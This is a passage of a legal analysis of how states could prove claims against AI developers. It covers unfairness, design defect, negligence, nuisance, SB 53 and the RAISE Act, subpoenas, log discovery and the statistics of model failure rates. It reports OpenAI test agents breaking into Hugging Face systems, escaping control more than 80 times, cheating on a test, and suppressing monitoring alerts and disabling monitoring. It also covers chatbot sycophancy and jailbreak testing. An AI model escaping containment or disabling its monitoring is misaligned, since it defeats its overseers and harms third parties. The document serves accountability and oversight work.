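Florida also claims that OpenAI's conduct was unfair, which doesn't depend on anything the company said. Under one test that Florida pleads, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A state would therefore have to weigh the harm from ChatGPT's dangerous answers against the value of all its good ones, which is much harder than showing that the dangerous ones exist.

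Florida lists designing and offering a dangerous product without adequate safety testing among the unfair practices. This is close to a design-defect claim, which is what people injured by a product usually bring. Governments seldom bring design-defect claims because the damages belong to the injured person, but much of the evidence is the same for both claims.

In most states, the plaintiff in a design-defect case has to show that the design was unreasonably dangerous and that it caused the injury, usually by pointing to a safer design the company could feasibly have used. Some courts also accept proof that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

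For a chatbot, the safer design might be a version that flatters users less or ends certain conversations about suicide. The plaintiff's expert would need to build or find that version, test it and the original on the same conversations, and show that the alternative gave fewer dangerous replies. The company would then ask what else had changed, since a model that refuses more questions about self-harm may also refuse a nurse or a worried parent.

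Sometimes the company has already built a safer alternative. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then its main model, because the update had made ChatGPT too agreeable, and restored the earlier version. Florida cites OpenAI's post about the episode. A state suing over flattery could argue that OpenAI had already been selling a safer design.

Later fixes, such as the teenage version of ChatGPT that OpenAI introduced in August 2026, are harder to use as evidence. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which most states have copied in some form, a plaintiff can't use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective. The rule is meant to avoid discouraging companies from making improvements. If the company disputes that a safer design was feasible, the plaintiff can still use the fix to show that it was.

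Causation is often the hardest element to prove. Users who harm themselves after long conversations with a chatbot may have been in distress long before, so an expert would have to separate the chatbot's contribution from other causes. A state seeking penalties or an injunction has some advantage over a family that sues, because it can rely on a pattern across many users.

### Negligence

To prove negligence, a plaintiff must show that the company owed a duty of care, that it failed to act as a reasonably careful company would have, and that this caused harm. The statutes California cites don't include negligence, but much of its complaint reads like a negligence case. The state says OpenAI removed protections from its models for testing, knew that they behaved unpredictably, and put them in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment."

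Judge Learned Hand turned the question of carelessness into an inequality in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A party is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of the accident that it would prevent, and L is the loss if the accident happens. Suppose that closer monitoring of test agents would cost $2 million and prevent a break-in that would do $500 million of damage. Skipping the monitoring is careless if the chance of the break-in is above 0.4 per cent. The state's expert might put the chance at 2 per cent and the company's at one in ten thousand. Juries don't do this sum, but they have to settle roughly the same disagreement, and for a new technology there is little history to settle it with. This is why the 80 incidents matter so much. They are at least a record of how often things went wrong.

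OpenAI's reply that every major lab has the same problem would be a defence in a negligence case, since common practice is evidence of what is reasonable, but it wouldn't be conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without working radios missed warnings of a storm and lost their barges. Hardly any tug owners supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owner responsible, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. An attorney general could make the same argument about AI labs, but would need experts to identify the precaution and show that it works.

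### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. Traditional examples are blocked roads and polluted rivers. Florida and California both plead public nuisance against OpenAI. The claim is attractive because a court can order the company to end the nuisance, a remedy called abatement. The state doesn't need to find a consumer the company misled.

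The court does need to find a danger to the public, which is difficult for California to prove because the July attack was on one company, which could sue for itself. The state therefore argues that OpenAI's testing threatens any computer connected to the internet, and it lists other alleged intrusions, including into foreign government databases that hold health information. OpenAI says it has built more isolated test environments since July, so California has to show how likely the company's agents are to get out again despite the changes. This is probably the most technical question in the complaint, and the state accuses OpenAI of withholding much of the evidence from its investigators.

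Courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court largely upheld a ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier, knowing that it was dangerous. In 2021, the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that the state's nuisance law didn't cover making, marketing and selling lawful products. OpenAI will probably cite the Oklahoma case against Florida, which is suing over a lawful product on general sale. The case is less of a threat to California's suit, because careless testing is more like a leak from a factory.

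### California's SB 53

A legislature can make the government's job easier by writing a specific duty into a statute. California did this for advanced AI with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

The statute (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) applies to "frontier developers," companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on large developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level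 help with a weapon such as a biological one, a serious crime or cyberattack committed by an unsupervised model, or a model that evades control.

Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and only large developers face them. The penalties go up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

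Legislators deliberately chose to require disclosure. California State Assembly staff noted that developers have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk, but don't have to meet any particular standard. It is therefore very easy to prove that a company has no framework, but it may be harder to prove that a company hasn't followed the one it has. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that OpenAI had rated the model high-risk for cybersecurity without applying the safeguards that its framework required for such models (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, which it believed this one couldn't. A court would have to interpret OpenAI's framework and then decide how autonomous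 the model was.

A state emergency official told legislators on August 10 that the Hugging Face attack, the first big test of SB 53's reporting duty, "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires that a model used deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may just have used every available means to finish the task. One break-in with limited damage is also weak evidence that a disaster is now more likely. With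 conditions like these, proving a breach of the reporting duty takes almost as much expert evidence as proving negligence.

The caption of California's complaint against OpenAI cites only the state's Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance statute, and the suit described in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) rests on the same two. The state's lawyers also say that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which sounds like a breach of SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so the state could use a breach of SB 53 as the unlawful practice without suing under SB 53 directly. It would have good reason to do so, because a judge can order OpenAI to change how it tests under the Unfair Competition Law, whereas the only sanction in SB 53 for breaking the framework or reporting duties is a penalty.

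### New York's RAISE Act and the vetoed SB 1047

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a narrower version that largely follows SB 53, and signed it in March 2026. It uses SB 53's thresholds for computing power and revenue and nearly the same definition of a reportable incident, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face might go unreported in New York too. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

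New York is still stricter in some ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, also describes a new state office that can write further rules, including about what companies must disclose after an incident. That office could fill some of the gap that the attack exposed.

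SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have gone much further. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm, meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from certain kinds of incident. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety plan, whether it followed the plan, how the plan compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. Developers would also have needed yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down.

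State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He is probably right about reporting, because the bill counted a model acting on its own without a user's request as an incident if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. A penalty for careless testing would have been hard to justify, given that the attack reached only five datasets.

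### Paperwork duties and care duties

Violations of duties to publish and report are relatively easy to prove, because the government only has to show that a company didn't post its framework or didn't submit a report within 15 days. A small attorney general's office could win such a case with archived web pages and the relevant dates. The documents are also useful later, because a company that breaks a published promise may have deceived people, and SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted versions for five years.

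But a company can complete all the paperwork and still run dangerous tests. Each developer also writes the framework it must follow, so a company that promises a lot takes on more legal risk than one that promises little. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

A duty of care addresses the danger itself and covers failures that no legislator predicted. California's legislators defined an incident mostly in terms of deaths, injuries and billion-dollar losses, but the first big incident was a swarm of agents cheating on a test. Courts have applied the standard of reasonable care to railways, drugs and aircraft without needing a new statute each time.

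A state that sues before a disaster has to persuade a judge, with test results and expert opinion, that a risk was unreasonable. The two sides' experts will disagree, as the engineers did in the General Motors brake case, and if the judge can't tell who is right, the state loses because it has the burden of proof. If the state waits for the disaster, the proof gets easier, but the duty has failed at its main purpose, which is to prevent harm. Companies can also fairly complain that they wouldn't know in advance how much care was enough.

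Some duties would avoid most of this because they depend on events that can be seen in a log. If developers had to report every case in which their model got into someone else's computer without permission, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack, with no need to argue about deception or catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena favour broader triggers, such as unexpected behaviour and safety failures, which would cover more incidents but leave more to argue over. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

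### Defences that come before the facts

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, courts can't treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This protects social networks from most suits over what their users post. It applies poorly to chatbots because they compose their own replies. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the legislators who wrote the section, have said that it doesn't protect generative AI. OpenAI would have a better Section 230 defense if ChatGPT was quoting the harmful material from a web page. The section doesn't protect a company's own advertising, and it would be an odd defense to a claim that AI agents had broken into a computer.

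The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle. If ChatGPT's replies are protected speech, a state trying to punish OpenAI for particular replies would have to pass a demanding constitutional test, even with strong evidence of harm. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's suit against Character.AI over her son's death to proceed, saying she wasn't prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the point. Misleading advertising has no First Amendment protection, which is another reason for states to lead with deception claims. California's complaint about testing is also fairly safe from a First Amendment defense, since hacking isn't speech.

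Congress could end several of these cases at once through federal preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill would threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act most directly. General bans on deception would probably survive, depending on the wording, but OpenAI could argue that California's suit over testing was an attempt to regulate development. President Trump has also issued an executive order against state AI laws, singling out Colorado's, as CIO Dive reported. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, but the Justice Department can challenge state laws in court.

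Companies can also challenge a statute before anyone enforces it against them. In December 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued California's attorney general over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train their models. The company argued in *xAI v. Bonta* that the law forced it to speak and took its trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued.

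SB 53 could face a similar challenge. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that California probably couldn't make online businesses write reports on how their services might harm children, because this forced them to give opinions on a controversial subject. A developer could make the same argument about having to describe catastrophic risks. The state would answer that SB 53 concerns the developer's own safety procedures and that developers may redact their trade secrets. If the developer won, California would lose the AI claims that are easiest to prove and would have to rely on claims of deception, unfairness and nuisance.

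## Getting logs, test results and documents from the company

In an AI case, the defendant holds most of the evidence needed to prove deception, unfairness or nuisance. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times, and it can do so only because OpenAI told the state's investigators.

### What to ask for, and how long it lasts

A government that has to prove how a model behaved will want five kinds of record.

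| Evidence | Who has it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of conversations or agent runs | The developer, with fragments held by users and by organisations the agents broke into | Often years for chats, unless the user or the company deletes them |
| Internal test results | The developer, sometimes an outside evaluator | Usually as long as the developer chooses |
| Incident reports | The developer, anyone it notified, sometimes a regulator | Years, once someone has filed them |
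| The exact model version, with its system prompt and filters | The developer | Until the developer replaces it, and perhaps in storage after that |
| Staff messages | The developer and its employees | Depends on settings; some chat programs delete messages within a day |

The model version is the easiest item to overlook. A product such as ChatGPT consists of a model, a system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions), filters that block some questions and answers, and settings such as how much randomness to allow. The developer can change any of these overnight and keep the product's name. An expert needs the logs to learn what real users asked and to count the bad answers, and needs the model to rerun those conversations with one thing changed, which is the best way to show cause.

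In the Hugging Face case, California says that OpenAI strips safeguards from its models while experimenting on them. The state therefore needs to test the experimental models and the test environment as they stood in July 2026, rather than the public version.

Outside organisations hold some of the evidence on agents. Hugging Face, for example, published its own technical timeline of the attack. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations by September 30. Each may have server logs that OpenAI cannot edit. A state can subpoena these organisations too, and should do so quickly because many organisations keep server logs for only a few weeks or months.

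The agents themselves may have damaged the records. According to Boone, California's complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A gap in an agent's log could therefore mean either that nothing happened or that the agent stopped the recording.

### The investigative subpoena

In June 2026, 42 attorneys general, led by New York's, served a subpoena on OpenAI. Its subjects included advertising, health data, minors and the tendency of models to flatter users, according to Tom's Hardware. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said it would respond "constructively."

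The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), issued in August, is a narrower example. It contained 16 requests about the July attack. The state wanted the names of everyone involved in the testing, the safety measures in place, all material on the unreleased model, and any notes that a model had apparently left for future versions of itself. OpenAI also had to preserve anything relevant and, for each relevant document that no longer existed, explain who had destroyed it, when, how and why.

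By default, Alabama asks for each page as an image at 300 dots per inch, which suits memos better than the logs of several hundred agents. Its request for "all materials" on the unreleased model might cover a working copy of the model, but OpenAI could reasonably read it as a request for documents. A state that wants the model itself should explicitly request its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour.

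If the company refuses or stalls, the attorney general has to ask a judge to order compliance. The government usually wins these motions because the test is lenient. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court said that a demand could pass even if it rested on "nothing more than official curiosity." But the company can spend months negotiating the demand's scope before anyone files a motion, then more months opposing the motion. A state with a filing deadline may accept less material than it asked for.

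### California's complaint about its subpoena

California opened its investigation in September 2026 and served a subpoena at the end of the month (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It sued less than seven weeks later. In its complaint, the state says that OpenAI had responded with "just a smattering" of public information, some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. The state also says that the company admitted to the 80 losses of control but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

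OpenAI told reporters that it had published reports on the attack, notified the affected organisations and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. The statement, as Smalley quotes it, doesn't address the redactions.

The public has only the state's account of what OpenAI handed over. Seven weeks isn't long for an investigation this broad, and companies normally produce documents in batches while the lawyers argue, so a thin first batch doesn't prove obstruction. The redactions look worse because OpenAI had already sent these messages to people outside the company, which makes it hard to call the contents privileged or secret. But it may have been hiding the recipients' names or details that would help other hackers.

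No public report mentions California asking a judge to enforce the subpoena before it sued. Suing gives the state discovery, but it had to write its complaint without most of the evidence. OpenAI may also ask the judge to delay discovery until after ruling on the company's legal defences.

### Stopping deletion

A company must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. Governments often send the company a preservation demand. This isn't a court order, and its main effect is to make it harder for the company to claim later that it saw no lawsuit coming. Fifteen attorneys general sent OpenAI a demand covering documents, data and communications after the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

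The penalties for losing evidence depend heavily on intent. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can order measures to repair the harm when electronic evidence is permanently lost because a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it. The judge can tell jurors to assume that the lost evidence was unfavourable, or decide the case against that party, only after finding that the party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, and automatic deletion rarely leaves proof of that intent.

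A judge can also suspend a deletion policy. OpenAI has normally erased a chat about 30 days after the user deletes it. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who was handling discovery in copyright suits against OpenAI by The New York Times and others, ordered the company to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected publicly that this broke its privacy promises to users. The obligation to keep new logs ended that September. A state could get a similar order but would probably face the same objection, and chats deleted before the order are usually gone.

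Models also become unavailable. Storing a retired model's weights costs little, but running them again takes suitable chips and software that the company may have stopped maintaining. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists. A promise like that doesn't necessarily cover the system prompt and filters that surrounded the model, or a version that lasted only a few days, such as the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. The logs from that week could show what the update told people, but without a working copy an expert couldn't test it against the version that OpenAI restored. A careful preservation demand would list the weights, prompts, filters and settings, with the dates when each was in use.

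### Twenty million conversations

The copyright suits show how far a court will go in ordering a company to produce logs. In July 2025 the news publishers asked for a sample of 120 million ChatGPT conversations from the tens of billions OpenAI had. OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed, and the publishers accepted while reserving the right to ask for more. In October OpenAI proposed instead to search the 20 million for material connected to the publishers' work and hand over only the matches, which it said would better protect users' privacy.

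In her *Order* of November 7, 2025, Judge Wang told OpenAI to produce all 20 million ChatGPT logs. She said the company had failed to explain why the existing protective order and the removal of identifying details weren't enough to protect users. She also cited a California case in which a judge had ordered Anthropic to give music publishers a full sample of five million records. In December she refused to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025).

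District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her rulings on January 5, 2026. The National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) sets out his reasons. He held that a judge doesn't have to choose the least burdensome form of discovery. He also held that conversations unrelated to the publishers' articles were still relevant because they could support OpenAI's fair use defence. He rejected OpenAI's comparison with an earlier wiretap case because users had given OpenAI their chats voluntarily and nobody disputed its right to keep them.

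The rejection of the keyword search matters most for a government, because if the company chooses the search terms and runs the search, the state gets many bad conversations but can't check what the search missed. OpenAI has since used the full sample for its own benefit, telling the court in October 2026 that its expert had found only 24 word-for-word copies in the 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The court hasn't ruled on that argument. If the sample is representative, the same rate across tens of billions of logs would mean at least 24,000 copies.

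The fight over a sample size that OpenAI had itself proposed took about six months, in a suit the Times had filed in December 2023. In July 2026 the publishers also asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had deleted ChatGPT logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search its training data and outputs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They rely on an OpenAI employee's testimony, which they say contradicts the company's earlier claims, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). If they are right, even well-funded plaintiffs can spend years not knowing which tools to ask for.

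A state asking for the same logs would face an objection that newspapers don't. The Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government, and the federal Stored Communications Act often requires a warrant before officials can make a provider hand over the contents of customers' messages. Courts haven't settled how either applies to conversations with a chatbot. Removing users' names would help the state answer the objection but would weaken some of its claims. To show that ChatGPT made people's delusions worse, for example, the state has to find out what happened to those people, and it can't trace them from anonymous logs.

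### Trade secrets and inspection

Developers will object that test methods, system prompts and weights are trade secrets, but this rarely blocks discovery altogether. Judges usually respond with a protective order, which limits who can see the material and what they can do with it. The most sensitive documents may go only to outside lawyers and approved experts. Such orders can also limit experts' later work in the industry, which a good expert may refuse to accept, and they may prevent officials from telling the public or another state what they have found. Judges can lift the secrecy later. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that newly unsealed records in the Times case showed the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, writing that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products.

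The federal rules let a party ask to "inspect, copy, test, or sample" electronic information, although the committee that drafted the rule warned that it creates no routine right to enter an opponent's systems. When material is too valuable to copy, the parties can agree to let the other side's experts inspect it on machines that the company controls. The publishers' experts searched OpenAI's training data this way. In November 2024 the publishers' lawyers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased search results from one of the machines, after the publishers' side had spent more than 150 hours searching. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change that the publishers had requested.

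Inspecting a model is harder than searching files. The company's engineers will probably have to set it up, so a state should insist on written proof that the weights, prompt and filters match those in use on the relevant dates. Unless the inspection protocol forbids it, the company can also watch what the state's experts type and learn the state's theory of the case.

### Safety reviews and lawyers

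Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and a related rule protects documents prepared for litigation. Both are a serious obstacle when a company investigates its own accident, because the company can have its lawyers commission the investigation and then claim that the report is protected legal work.

A company's claim that an incident report is privileged doesn't always succeed. After a hacker broke into Capital One's systems in 2019, the bank's lawyers commissioned a report from a security firm. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the bank to hand it over, mainly because the firm already worked for the bank and would have written much the same report without a lawsuit. An AI developer that routinely reviews its incidents would face a similar argument. Privilege also doesn't cover the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn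 v. United States* (1981), so a state that can't get the lawyers' analysis of an AI agent's escape can still demand the logs and question the engineers.

A state first has to know what the company is withholding. Alabama told OpenAI to list each withheld document with its author, recipients, date, subject and the reason for claiming privilege. Such lists are tedious to check, but they gave the Justice Department a way to challenge Google's privilege claims. Judge Leonie Brinkema later criticised Google for misusing the privilege.

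### The data in the crashed Tesla

In April 2019 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, hit a parked vehicle in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Electrek reports that within about three minutes the car had sent Tesla a package of video and sensor data and marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla later told the plaintiffs that the data didn't exist.

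Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, describe how the plaintiffs obtained that data. In 2024, after years of failed requests, their lawyers recovered the car's control units from the Florida Highway Patrol. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it held. A hacker enlisted by the plaintiffs objected, because starting the unit could trigger a software update and overwrite the data. He worked from a forensic copy instead and found the files within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received them. The plaintiffs' expert witness, Alan Moore, explained the recovery at trial.

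Tesla said it had been clumsy and hadn't meant to hide anything. Judge Beth Bloom didn't find enough evidence that the failure was intentional, but she made Tesla pay for the recovery. Electrek has since reported that she sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" violations, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding. The jury put a third of the blame on Tesla and ordered it to pay $243 million. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and Tesla has appealed.

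The two sides drew different conclusions from the data. The car had detected a pedestrian about 116 feet away, and the plaintiffs said it should have warned the driver. Tesla said the same recording proved that an attentive driver had time to react. The dispute over the missing files probably hurt Tesla too, as a person familiar with the company's thinking told the two reporters.

The plaintiffs succeeded because a police force had kept a physical object that held a copy of the data. A chatbot user has a transcript at most, and the model and its settings never leave the developer's servers. This route is closing even for cars. The hacker who recovered the data said Tesla had tightened access so much that he couldn't do the same for a crash today.

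### Whistleblowers and incident reports

An insider can tell a state what records exist and what the company calls them, so the state can make a specific request that is harder to evade. Federal law protects people who give trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation, but it doesn't clearly protect people who share them with outside researchers. Duball cites a report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them had been the company's contact for the outside groups Redwood Research and METR in its reviews of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the employees had mishandled sensitive information.

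Alabama asked OpenAI to identify everyone at the company who had raised a concern about the safety of model testing. The answer would help the state find useful witnesses, but it would also require OpenAI to compile a list of its internal critics. The 15 attorneys general therefore had reason to demand protection against retaliation as well as the preservation of documents.

Insiders also have limits as witnesses. An employee may remember an alarming test without knowing how often the result recurred, and the company will point to any grievance the employee has against it. Copied documents can cause trouble for the government's own lawyers if some are privileged. A leak is most useful when it helps the government get an official copy of the same record.

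Mandatory incident reports provide a state with dates and descriptions that the company can't easily retract. But the company decides what counts as an incident, and a report usually covers only the failures. To calculate a failure rate, the state also needs data on the uneventful runs, which it has to get from the logs.

A company can report only what it has noticed, and its employees can leak only what somebody wrote down or saw.

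## Measuring what a model does for use as evidence

Once a state has the logs or a working copy of the model, its expert has to produce a number from them that a judge can use. The claim "ChatGPT gives dangerous advice to minors" is too vague for court, because OpenAI will ask which version of ChatGPT, which minors and how dangerous the advice is. The state should settle these points before it runs any tests.

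A claim that someone could prove or disprove might be that, from May to July 2026, ChatGPT's default model gave a dangerous reply in at least 1 in 10,000 conversations in which users whose accounts gave an age of 13 to 17 asked how to lose weight quickly. A reply counts as dangerous if two out of three dietitians think it could seriously injure a child who followed it. The claim specifies the model version, the users, the prompts, what counts as a failure and who grades the replies. The share of these conversations with a dangerous reply is the failure rate.

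The risk looks very different when measured per conversation than when measured per user over a year. If 1 in 10,000 such conversations produces a dangerous reply, and the risk is the same each time, a teenager who has five a day has about a one-in-six chance of getting a dangerous reply within a year. OpenAI would prefer to quote the much lower rate per conversation.

Researchers often get the unit of measurement wrong, according to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly from Microsoft. The paper examines tests of "jailbreaks", tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. One study had reported that a new trick worked 89 per cent of the time and an older one 31 per cent. But the new trick got 392 tries at each question and the older one a single try. If each try has a 1 per cent chance of drawing a bad reply, 392 tries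 will draw at least one 98 per cent of the time.

They also checked some of the prompts that testers treat as harmful. One set of 160 included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Only one of ten prompts that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political uses clearly did. A defence lawyer could take a jury through such a list prompt by prompt.

### Logs, test prompts and single incidents

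Logs are the best evidence of what real users received, and the company will usually argue that the state's sample of them isn't representative. A sample drawn from complaints or a keyword search isn't representative, however large it is. A random sample answers most of this objection, although some users will have deleted their chats and some teenagers will have lied about their age. Judges are used to samples. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the Supreme Court let workers at a pork plant prove their unpaid time with averages from an expert's video recordings.

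Rare failures are hard to find in logs, even when a state has plenty of logs. If a model fails in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, the 20 million conversations that OpenAI had to give the news publishers would contain about 2,000 failures, but nobody can read 20 million conversations. A team might be able to read a random sample of 10,000, which would contain one failure on average.

Test prompts let the state concentrate on questions the model is most likely to answer badly, and ask another version of the model the same questions. The standard objection is that no real user would write such prompts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), Kaur, a researcher at the security company APIsec, compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries. The test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real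 queries. But the real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble what people write when they are trying to misuse a model.

A state can answer the attack by using the logs to weight its test results. Suppose the model gives a dangerous reply to 2 per cent of test questions about crash diets, and the logs show that teenagers ask 50,000 such questions a day. That suggests about 1,000 dangerous replies a day, if the test questions are like the real ones. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes one way to check this, using the example of a law firm that wants to rely on AI for draft memos. The firm would sample the requests its lawyers had logged, have someone separately list the right authorities for each, and score the drafts against the lists. It would also test its claim on different examples from those it used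 to develop it. A state's expert should do the same, because prompts chosen for having failed once will exaggerate the failure rate.

A single incident is the easiest proof to explain, and although it is also the easiest to dismiss as a fluke, it is sometimes enough. Pennsylvania's 2026 suit against Character.AI relies on a state investigator's chat with a character that allegedly claimed to be a licensed doctor and gave a fake Pennsylvania licence number, according to Michigan Public (2026). The state accuses the company of the unlawful practice of medicine, and one such chat may be enough to show a violation. The company responded that its characters are fictional and meant for entertainment. If the state wanted a penalty for every violation, it would have to find out how many other users had similar chats with the character.

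### How many tests are enough

Suppose a model fails 1 time in 10,000 and a tester gives it 10,000 prompts. The chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

So the tester has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no failures at all.

A company whose model passes every test will want to present the result as proof of safety. To judge how much it proves, a statistician calculates the highest failure rate, p, at which n tests would still have a 5 per cent chance of producing no failures, 5 per cent being the conventional threshold. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives roughly p = 3/n. Zero failures in 10,000 tests are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, or 30,000 failures a day if the model handles 100 million conversations a day. To lower that limit to one in a million, the company would need about three million tests without a failure.

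How much testing is enough should depend on how bad it would be to miss a problem, and Kaur calculates the amount. A regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and who starts out undecided, would need 915 tests with no failures to be satisfied that a model fails 0.5 per cent of the time rather than 1 per cent. The same regulator would need about 92,000 to be satisfied that it fails 1 time in 20,000 rather than 1 in 10,000.

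Kaur also compares one observed failure with a clean test of 520 prompts, where the evidence has to decide between a given failure rate and half that rate. The single failure is stronger evidence only if failures are rarer than about 1 in 750. This helps a state that is suing over a rare disaster, since the company's clean test may be weaker evidence than the state's one bad transcript.

Proving that a safer design was feasible means comparing two versions of the model. Suppose the version that the company sold gives dangerous replies to 16 per cent of a set of difficult prompts and the alternative to 10 per cent. The number of trials that each version needs is approximately

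n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5 per cent, counting errors in both directions (a two-sided test). The 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. Here n = 7.84 × 0.2244 ÷ 0.0036, or about 490 trials of each version. With only 100 of each, the state would have roughly a one-in-four chance of detecting the improvement. The company's expert could then truthfully testify that the state had found no statistically significant difference.

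Comparing rare failure rates takes an impractical number of trials. Showing that a new design cuts the rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 takes about 470,000 trials of each version. The state will therefore want to use prompts that often cause failures, but those are the prompts the company can most easily call unrealistic.

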